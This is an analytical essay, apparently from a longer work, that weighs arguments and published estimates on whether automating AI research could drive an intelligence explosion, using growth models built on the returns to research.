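In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected superhuman machines to transform human life by 2045, a change known as the singularity. Kurzweil relied on what he called the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to make the next.

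Allen and Greaves replied that faster computers would not be enough. Someone would also have to write the software, which they thought would require a deep scientific understanding of the human mind. Such science tends to slow down, because the more closely researchers study a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more specialised knowledge they need. Allen and Greaves called this slowdown the complexity brake.

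Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. The human genome, once compressed, holds only about 50 million bytes of information, and he attributed roughly half of that to the brain. He concluded that the brain's complexity must come mostly from repeated patterns and from learning. He also denied that software lagged behind hardware. He noted that over fifteen years, better algorithms had made one planning problem 43,000 times faster to solve, while faster processors had made it a thousand times faster.

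Kurzweil was closer than Allen to the truth about how people would build capable AI. Developers wrote fairly short training programs and let neural networks learn the complicated part from data, without first working out how the mind works. But a short program can still be hard to improve, so the complexity brake might apply to AI research itself. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, revives Allen's idea in this form. It predicts that models will become central to developing their successors, but that adding compute and agents will bring increasing waste and repetition. How much this matters depends on how quickly the difficulty rises, which Allen did not quantify.

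### Measuring how fast ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated such figures for several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They define research productivity as

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{yearly percentage growth in the result}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

The result might be the number of transistors that fit on a chip, or the yield of a maize field. The effective number of researchers is total research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so it counts equipment as well as people. If an industry needs twice as many researchers to keep growing at the same percentage rate, its research productivity has halved.

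Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The growth rate stayed at about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, but the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 7 per cent a year, halving every ten years. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research productivity had fallen by more than 5 per cent a year since the 1930s.

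These results depend on counting progress in percentages. Increasing a chip's transistor count by 35 per cent meant adding about a thousand transistors in the early 1970s and about a billion in 2014. By 2014, each extra transistor therefore took tens of thousands of times less research. Both ways of counting are correct, and much of the dispute about an intelligence explosion is about which one applies to intelligence.

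### Thorstad's case against accelerating growth

Thorstad uses the chip figures in the most thorough philosophical case against the intelligence explosion. He gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence could keep growing at an accelerating rate over several orders of magnitude.

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict an intelligence explosion. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers growth like this so unlikely in advance that only very strong evidence, not a few suggestive considerations, could make it credible. He also warns against assuming that fast growth will continue. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known model published in 1960 projected it would become infinite by 2026. Growth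 has since slowed, and the United Nations now expects the population to level off.

Defenders can answer that growth has accelerated before. The world economy grew much faster after the invention of farming than before it, and faster again after the Industrial Revolution. This history makes it more plausible that AI could speed up research several times over. It gives little support to the claim that intelligence will grow a thousandfold in eighteen months, since nothing in economic history has grown nearly that fast.

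Thorstad's second reason is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so the easy ones go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but crop yields grew more slowly. The drug figures probably overstate the effect, because regulators also came to demand larger and more expensive trials. But the same pattern appears in so many fields that it would be surprising if AI research were an exception.

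Thorstad considers whether AI systems doing research might escape this rising difficulty even if human researchers can't. He grants that people must spend longer and longer learning what is already known before they can add to it, and that machines would have much less trouble with this. But he argues that the rest of the difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents", so machines would also face harder problems once the easy ones had been solved.

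His third reason is bottlenecks. If an algorithm spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, it will never run more than ten times faster, however much the other steps improve. Thorstad suggests that the basic methods of computing may have little room left for improvement, because computer scientists have worked on them for so long. This seems wrong for AI, given how far researchers have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2. His argument is stronger for steps outside the computer, such as mining materials and building factories.

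The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) notes that Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while about 80 per cent went on plants that produced uranium and plutonium. A laboratory full of geniuses could not have built the bomb without those plants. The example is a good reason to doubt that brilliant machines would quickly transform industry. It is less relevant to a software intelligence explosion, which would use existing chips, though researchers would still have to share them.

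A bottleneck can also still allow a weaker kind of explosion. If a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, AI research is limited to ten times its present speed. Thorstad would then be right about the strong claim, but there would still be a decade of progress per year, which is the pace that worries Ord.

The fourth reason is physics. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will eventually meet limits of this kind. That is surely true, but where the limits are matters a great deal. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on far less power than a data centre uses.

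### Does intelligence grow more slowly than its inputs?

Thorstad's fifth reason is that large increases in computing power bring only small increases in intelligence. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also notes that the best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but that hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

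A post by Princeton CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, shows what such returns would do to a machine that improves itself. Suppose the rate at which intelligence $I$ grows is proportional to its logarithm:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \propto \log I$$

A machine a thousand times more intelligent than another would then improve itself only slightly faster. After a long time $T$, its intelligence $I$ would be roughly proportional to $T \log T$, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. If the rate were proportional to $I$, growth would be exponential, and if it were proportional to $I^2$, as in Bostrom's explosive model, intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. The post describes it as "very plausible" that designing machines, like chess, has sharply diminishing returns, but nobody has proved it.

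As Ord pointed out, the chess evidence is weak because progress is linear only when measured in Elo points. Thorstad anticipates a complaint about his measures and invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to supply others that grow exponentially. He could find none when his paper appeared in 2024. In 2025, METR published one, its time horizons, which have since doubled every few months.

This answers Thorstad's challenge as he put it, but it doesn't show that the returns to effort are good. AI companies were also increasing their computing power and research staff very quickly, so the horizon may have grown exponentially only because those inputs did. A system that can do a ten-hour task also isn't, in any obvious sense, ten times as intelligent as one that can do a one-hour task. Thorstad is right that anyone who talks about a thousandfold increase in intelligence should say what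 has increased.

### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then argues that the leading defences of the intelligence explosion don't meet the burden of proof. He objects that Chalmers's example, which compares Turing with the average person, comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also says Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. If Turing's design ability was far above average, the example no longer shows that a small difference in designers' ability leads to a large difference in their designs.

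Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting easy improvement are plausible, such as that a system could be given more to read or faster hardware, but Thorstad sees no reason to think that the improvement would continue for long enough. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has gained only a limited amount from it. Other reasons, such as the possibility of a single decisive insight, seem to him to restate the hope of an explosion without adding evidence for it.

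The last group contains only Bostrom's argument from history. He supposed that AI's capability had doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, as Moore's law and better software might suggest. The same effort would then have produced ever larger gains, so recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement, would have fallen as capability rose. If it kept falling once machines did the work, growth would be explosive. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, since chip research grew 18-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

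The correction is fair, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Even with the 18-fold increase included, the effort needed for each extra transistor fell enormously, only a little more slowly than Bostrom assumed. If transistors measured intelligence, his model would still predict an explosion. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. If each doubling of transistors adds only the same amount of intelligence, the effort needed for each gain did rise 18-fold, and Bostrom's loop would fade.

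### When rising difficulty fails to slow progress

Rising difficulty slows progress only if research capacity grows more slowly than difficulty does. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, the density of transistors on chips doubled about 21 times, while the research needed for a doubling rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took only about 14 per cent more research than the last.

If every doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, each doubling would have taken about 57 per cent as long as the one before. If the first had taken two years, infinitely many doublings would have taken less than five years in total, even though ideas got harder to find at every step. Chips didn't do research, but AI systems could, and more efficient systems could run in larger numbers on the same chips.

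The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for the American economy as a whole, where Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that each doubling of productivity takes roughly eight times as much research as the last. If the number of researchers only doubled each time, each doubling of productivity would take about four times as long as the one before. Finding out whether AI research is more like chips or more like the whole economy requires evidence about AI itself, not just research productivity in other fields. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson look at AI directly in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and conclude that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

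Thorstad allows for this reply in a footnote. He accepts that artificial researchers might be more intelligent than people, remember more and learn faster, and says his claim is only about how much progress a fixed amount of research produces. In a blog series about the paper, he left this qualification out and wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace of doubling will steadily slow, even if AI systems eventually do all the research. The chip example shows why this is a mistake.

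The paper avoids the mistake but never compares the two rates. Thorstad is right that even a small rise in difficulty becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement, but growth in research capacity compounds too. His argument therefore gives good reason to think that nobody has established the strong claim, but much less reason to think, as he does, that its falsity "should be uncontroversial". A defender who shows that capacity is growing faster than difficulty today still has not shown that this will continue for several more factors of ten, since difficulty may rise more steeply as the remaining ideas run out.

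### Hanson on many small discoveries

Robin Hanson doubts a sudden leap for a different reason. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he treated a mind's ability as the sum of many pieces of knowledge and technique, each of which somebody had to discover or learn. He thinks large general insights are rare and account for a small part of progress. If he is right, no single missing insight would quickly turn a mediocre machine into a superhuman one. One project would also struggle to get far ahead of its rivals, because they could copy or buy most of the pieces.

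*Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* includes a simple model of Hanson's that leads to a similar conclusion. In the model, the computing power that different tasks require follows a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the amount by the same factor. Even if computing power grows exponentially, it moves along this scale at a constant rate, so machines would take over tasks a few at a time.

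The history of language models partly supports each side. The transformer was a single design that helped in many fields at once, the sort of general advance Yudkowsky expected. But the models also needed vast amounts of text, much of it containing the kind of knowledge Hanson had in mind, which people had gained piece by piece. Jerry Han's results on the value of better training data also fit Hanson's account, as does the fact that several companies have stayed close to the frontier.

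However, Hanson's argument counts mainly against an explosion that is sudden and local. If progress consists of many small discoveries, a million artificial researchers could look for them in parallel, and overall progress might still be very fast. Hanson has long thought that the world economy could start doubling every few weeks or months once machines can replace human workers. He expects this growth to come from an economy of competing machines and firms, with no single system far in the lead.

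### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

The technology writer Ramez Naam made the most detailed recent case from diminishing returns in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, and eventually to carry out research on its own. But he thinks a runaway loop of self-improvement would need a major conceptual breakthrough. He estimates from current data that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

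On the simplest reading, this means that a gain in AI of ten units, on some suitable scale, now leads to a further gain of only one or two. That leads to a gain of a fraction of a unit, and further gains soon become negligible. AI would still be speeding up its own development, but most of the progress would come from people and money outside the loop. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found the loop too weak so far.

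Naam's case depends on how sharply returns diminish, and he describes the possibilities in a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*. Under a power law, output grows as input raised to some fixed power below 1. If the power is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input, and if it is 0.1, it takes 1,024 times. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in input adds the same amount of output. In the worst cases, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and output may stop growing altogether.

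These differences determine what automated researchers could achieve. Suppose the pace of research grows only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, while each doubling of software efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research than the last. Difficulty then eventually grows faster than the gains from extra researchers, and the loop dies out. According to Naam, the clearest experiments on large teams of AI agents show logarithmic returns or worse. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

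Naam also notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. This comparison may make the return on tokens look worse than it is, because the company's chips limit how many experiments it can run, and some of the tokens may have gone into choosing better ones. Experiments on teams of agents solving hard problems are also imperfect evidence about research, where a larger team can pursue many different problems at once. Naam acknowledges that these experiments are few and have flaws.

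A more general objection is that the choice of axes can decide whether a curve shows steeply diminishing returns. Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. He cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five more points correspond to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in research effort adds ten points. On a chart of ECI points, the returns are logarithmic, the kind Naam considers too weak. But ten points also correspond to a fourfold increase in the time horizon. On a chart of the time horizon in hours, the same progress follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.6, so roughly tripling the effort doubles the horizon, however long it already is.

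Neither chart shows whether the loop can sustain itself. That depends on how much research the improved model can do, and a gain of ten points might make research 10 per cent faster or four times faster. An estimate that covers the whole loop doesn't depend on the choice of scale, because if gains look smaller on one scale, each point on it adds more to the speed of research. But such an estimate needs a figure for how much better models speed up research. METR (2026) calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in its own model of the loop, and says that it can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Naam describes his factor of five to ten as a "tentative calibration", and it could be much too high or much too low.

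## Whether AI progress can outrun the rising difficulty of AI research

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, thinks the debate depends on whether AI's ability to do research grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Economists compare the two using the returns to research, $r$. Progress accelerates if $r$ stays above 1 and slows if it stays below 1. Most published estimates for AI are somewhat above 1, but nearly all have ranges that also include values below 1.

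### The growth equation

Let $S$ be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. If new methods let the same chips do twice as much, $S$ has doubled. Let $I$ be cumulative research effort, which is all the work that researchers, human or artificial, have put in so far. The simplest model assumes that

$$S = I^{\,r}$$

so $r$ is the number of times software doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If $r$ is 2, twice the effort makes software four times as good. If $r$ is 0.5, twice the effort makes it only 1.4 times as good.

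In this model, ideas get harder to find for any value of $r$. To double $S$, researchers must multiply cumulative effort by $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new work as the one before. The multiple is about 1.4 at $r = 2$, 2 at $r = 1$ and 4 at $r = 0.5$.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When $S$ doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many artificial researchers, so research effort per month is proportional to $S$:

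$$\frac{dI}{dt} = cS$$

The constant $c$ depends on how many chips there are. Each doubling now takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last, but twice as large a workforce does it. So

$$\frac{\text{time for this doubling}}{\text{time for the last one}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

This ratio is below 1 when $r$ is above 1, equal to 1 when $r$ is 1, and above 1 when $r$ is below 1. Calculus gives the same answer, because the first two equations combine to give $S$ a growth rate of $rc\,S^{\,1-1/r}$, which rises with $S$ only if $r$ is above 1.

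Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes six months.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together (about a thousandfold gain) | All later doublings included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years | No limit |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7 years | 27 years | No limit |

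In the top two rows, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so progress in the model becomes infinite by a definite date. But $r = 1.2$ and $r = 1$ look similar for quite a while. The third doubling takes 4.8 months at $r = 1.2$ and 6 months at $r = 1$, and nobody measures AI software precisely enough to be confident of that difference. Even at $r = 0.7$, software gets four times better in the first 14 months, which would look like an explosion to people at the time.

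### The same returns can give different speeds

This model assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a month. Chan and colleagues use a more flexible version:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto E^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is software quality and $E$ is effective research labour. The exponent $\lambda$ shows how much the pace rises with extra researchers, and $\beta$ shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns to research are $r = \lambda/\beta$, and the simple model is the special case in which $\lambda = 1$. (Readers who go on to Ord should know that he uses the letter $r$ for a different quantity, $1 + \lambda - \beta$.)

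Chan and colleagues' forecast of a tenfold speed-up within a year and a half depends on $\lambda$ as well as $r$. They took their values from estimates that Ho and Whitfill published through Epoch AI in 2025, which average $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$ over three areas of AI research. A $\lambda$ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. This is surprising, because researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work, and economists who use this equation normally assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1.

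If $r$ stays at about 1.4 but $\lambda$ is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, it takes nearly four years. Progress still accelerates in both cases, since $r$ hasn't changed, but a government would have more than twice as long to respond if $\lambda$ is 0.5.

The number of researchers may also matter in a way that no fixed $\lambda$ captures. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a parameter to the usual model that limits how much research can go on in parallel. If a problem has only a thousand parts that people can work on at once, the ten-thousandth researcher adds very little. All the historical data come from a field with thousands of researchers, so they are a poor guide to what would happen with millions.

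### Where an explosion would stop

At $r = 2$, the twentieth doubling in the example takes about six hours. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, so long before then, progress must either stop relying on runs that long or stop accelerating at this rate. Ord starts from the fact that improvement comes in rounds, each of which takes time. If no round can be shorter than a week, say, only finitely many fit into any year, and each adds a finite amount. Improvement can reach infinity by a definite date only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. If they took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time would still grow without limit.

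Even if each round of improvement has a minimum length, progress can still accelerate, because each round could bring a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord expects a loop with increasing returns to produce this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but doesn't approach infinity at a fixed date. Most economic models exclude this pattern because improvement in them is continuous.

Software will also run into ceilings, and Ord describes several that an explosion might reach. Neural networks may fall far short of the best possible algorithm for the same computers, and silicon chips far short of the best possible hardware. Training data lack much of what people know but never put into words. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments and couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. An explosion could stall at any of these ceilings, and explosions that began from different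 systems might end at different levels.

In the equation, reaching a ceiling means that $r$ falls below 1 and keeps falling. How soon that happens can matter more than the value of $r$ today. If there is room for only a tenfold improvement, and the first doubling again takes six months, AI reaches the limit in about 14 months at $r = 2$, 20 months at $r = 1$ and 29 months at $r = 0.7$. These times are not very different, and in none of these cases do machines become a thousand times better. The returns to research make a dramatic difference only if much more improvement is possible.

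Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought tried to combine both considerations in their 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They guessed that there was about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. Either outcome would meet the weaker definition of an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months, but would fall short of the unlimited growth in the equation.

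Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything very remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system's accuracy on its tasks reaches 100 per cent. METR's time horizon is a similar measure. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at tasks like the ones METR uses, but it might still be unable to learn on the job.

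### The published estimates

If research effort has been growing at a steady rate, $r$ is easy to calculate in principle:

$$r \approx \frac{\text{growth rate of software}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

An economist therefore needs to know how quickly researchers have reduced the compute needed for a fixed result and how quickly the number of researchers has grown.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in several areas in a 2025 Forethought report and found values between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden later gave a central estimate of 1.2, based on computer vision. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) studied computer chess and found 0.83. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field. Tadepalli compares these results with his own, from October 2026. The last column below uses the simple model, so $\lambda =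 1$.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of $r$ | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several areas | None given | 1–4 | 0.59–1 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
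| Tadepalli (2026) | Four measures of efficiency combined | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |

Ho and Whitfill's third area had an even wider range, from 0.38 to 2.71. Among the estimates with a central value, only their language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1, and only just. That range is a 90 per cent interval, and a 95 per cent interval, such as Tadepalli's, would be wider. The estimates also aren't independent, because the same few researchers produced several of them and two rely on computer vision. The rows with a central value above 1 are therefore not separate pieces of evidence for an explosion.

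Still, language models are the technology in question, and the estimate for them is the highest. Computer chess is a much smaller field with a different history. On this evidence alone, fully automated research seems somewhat more likely than not to speed up at first.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to Smith's summary of their 2026 essay, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate a model of the feedback loop and conclude from it that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely than it would be if difficulty were constant. But ideas also get harder to find at $r = 2$, so we can't conclude from this alone that $r$ is below 1. Their point about cost also depends on what counts as a unit of progress. And spending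 includes chips, whereas $r$ in a software intelligence explosion concerns only research labour.

### Better AI and cheaper AI

All of these calculations treat having better researchers as equivalent to having more of them, the assumption that Chan and colleagues called potentially questionable. Tadepalli's model relies less on this assumption because it separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

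Tadepalli shows that an intelligence explosion requires AI both to get cheaper to run and to learn new tasks. If AI gets cheaper to run but learns no new tasks, the tasks that only people can do limit progress, however many artificial researchers there are. If AI learns more tasks but gets no cheaper to run, the developer has to spread the same chips over more work, and the artificial workforce never grows. Each kind of progress therefore has its own value of $r$, and in the long run the smaller value determines whether progress accelerates.

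For efficiency, he estimates that the compute needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading AI companies have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. He divides the logarithm of the first factor (0.92) by that of the second (0.86) and gets 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so capability is harder to estimate. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software. He uses human completion times on METR's tasks to gauge how much research work lies in tasks of each length, and estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. This gives a return of 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

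That return looks well above 1, but it rests on little data. Tadepalli used 96 tasks with measured completion times, and only 15 of them took longer than four hours. Those 15 determine his estimate of how much work lies in long tasks, including projects that take months. The return would have been about 1.4 if he had set the cut-off at one hour, and also about 1.4 if he had assumed that no research task could make up for a shortage of another. With both changes, it would have been roughly 0.5.

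The calculation also assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But some short research tasks are hard for AI, such as deciding which experiment to run after confusing results. If AI still can't do a few of these tasks as its time horizon grows, they could hold up research for longer than his estimate suggests.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges he considered plausible. Returns to both capability and efficiency were above 1 in 49 per cent of draws. Only returns to capability were above 1 in 37 per cent, only returns to efficiency in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. Returns to efficiency were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws, and reducing his central estimate of them by about 6 per cent would prevent an explosion in the model.

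Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose and on counting any draw in which both returns exceed 1, however slightly, as an explosion. In the simple model, if $r = 1.07$ and the first doubling takes six months, software improves a thousandfold in 49 months, compared with 60 months under steady exponential growth. Few people would call that an explosion while it was happening. On the other hand, machines might choose research directions much better than any human could, and the model includes this only as a gain in efficiency. Many forecasters who expect an explosion think this ability would matter a great deal.

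### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as software progress. Tadepalli's efficiency figure combines four measures. The table below divides each by the same growth in research staff.

| Measure of progress | Yearly improvement | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, leaving out cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
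| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed accuracy in predicting text | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Compute needed to train image classifiers to a fixed accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Gains from training innovations that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |

The last row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who retrained older neural networks with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but almost all of it came from changes, such as the transformer, that help large models much more than small ones. Only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale.

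The stock of chips is fixed in a software intelligence explosion, so gains that depend on adding chips would stop. For example, an innovation might make small models twice as efficient and large ones fifty times as efficient. As companies bought more chips and trained larger models, its measured benefit would have risen from twofold towards fiftyfold without further research. Estimates of $r$ that include such gains are probably too high.

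But 0.1 is almost certainly too low. Automated researchers would start with today's enormous computers, so they could look for innovations that work best at that scale and get the full benefit immediately. The true figure is probably between 0.1 and the higher values in the table, but those values are very uncertain. For example, the value for image classifiers could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.4.

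Falling prices can overstate progress in AI research. The price of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of that is due to cheaper hardware. Developers can also get the same performance from a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, by training it for longer or on the output of a larger one. This takes extra training compute, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would have less compute for other work.

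Economists also disagree about how to measure research effort. Research and engineering staff across the AI sector have grown by about 23 per cent a year, far more slowly than staff at the leading companies. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency figure by that growth would give an $r$ of about 4.4. If research effort also includes compute for experiments, it has grown faster and $r$ falls to 0.8. The right measure depends partly on how far extra thinking can replace experiments, the subject of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

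Counting authors of papers, as Ho and Whitfill did, also has problems. Chan and colleagues point out that a narrow definition of the field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas it uses, while a broad one includes people who contribute nothing to it. This wouldn't matter if all these groups grew at the same rate, but there is no reason to expect that.

The measurements often cover different periods as well. Tadepalli's staff figures mostly start in late 2022, but three of his four measures of efficiency rely largely on earlier years. Estimates based on training also tend to leave out improvements made afterwards, such as reinforcement learning and better harnesses, and including them would raise $r$. So there are known errors in both directions, and nobody can say with much confidence which are larger.

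### Why the loop can be too weak today even if $r$ is above 1

Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback loop is still too weak to keep itself accelerating is compatible with the estimates of $r$ above 1. Those estimates describe what would happen after AI had taken over all of AI research, while Cunningham and colleagues asked whether present systems could keep progress accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute.

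A small change to the simple model shows how both can be right. Suppose that doubling $S$ multiplies total research effort by $2^e$. With full automation, $e$ is 1, because twice the efficiency means twice the workforce. While people still do much of the work, $e$ is smaller. Progress accelerates only if

$$r \times e > 1$$

If $r$ is 1.4, for example, a doubling of software must raise research effort by at least 64 per cent to sustain the loop. If it raises effort by only 20 per cent, $e$ is about 0.26 and the product of $e$ and $r$ is 0.37, so the loop fades. Naam estimates that the loop must become five to ten times stronger, which would put the product between 0.1 and 0.2 if he measures strength in a comparable way.

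The value of $e$ depends on how much the next improvement in AI will add to the speed of research, not on the total speed-up so far. METR's November 2026 estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed describes that total. A company might get a large one-off boost from AI that writes code, then find that slightly better code makes little further difference.

As AI takes over more kinds of research work, $e$ should rise towards 1. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The estimates by Naam and by Cunningham and colleagues are therefore good evidence that an explosion had not started at the time, but weaker evidence about what full automation would do.

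An $r$ below 1 would not rule out every kind of explosion. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy where research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. They find that these two feedback loops can offset diminishing returns to ideas.

Suppose we extend the simple model so that automated researchers also improve chips, and better chips let more researchers run. If each kind of research receives a fixed share of the workforce, progress accelerates when the two returns add up to more than 1. With returns of 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, neither loop would accelerate alone, but together they would, because their returns add up to 1.2. This explosion would take longer to get going, since someone has to manufacture and install the chips after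 the AI designs them.

### What data would narrow the range

Better figures for efficiency progress would do the most to reduce uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. An explosion occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. AI companies could provide much of the missing data by reporting how much compute their own models need, year by year, to do the same research tasks equally well.

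Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. That would let economists separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of more chips. All current estimates rely on years when the numbers of both grew together.

Ho and Whitfill think experiments would be even more useful than better historical data. A developer could give teams of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 AI agents the same chips and ask each team to make a model more efficient within a month. Comparing the teams would show how much extra researchers add, which is $\lambda$. The developer could then start again from the best team's result and see how much smaller the next month's gains were, which would help estimate $\beta$. The largest team would be expensive to run, and a month may be too short for the most important kinds of discovery,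 but the estimates would not rely on counts of people who published papers in past years.

Ord would like companies to report how long each round of improvement takes them, because we can't infer how short the rounds could become from any amount of data on $r$. He also shows that we can't establish whether growth would continue towards infinity by measuring returns over a limited period, since two curves can match exactly over that period and separate afterwards. A government could learn a good deal about the next few doublings from an experiment run in 2027, but much less about the twentieth.

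## Whether more thinking can replace computing power and experiments

The condition that $r$ must exceed 1 assumes that enough research labour, human or artificial, will produce progress with whatever chips a company has. But researchers find out what works in AI by running experiments, which require chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, a growing workforce of artificial researchers might spend most of its time waiting for results. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson ranks this among the strongest objections to such an explosion.

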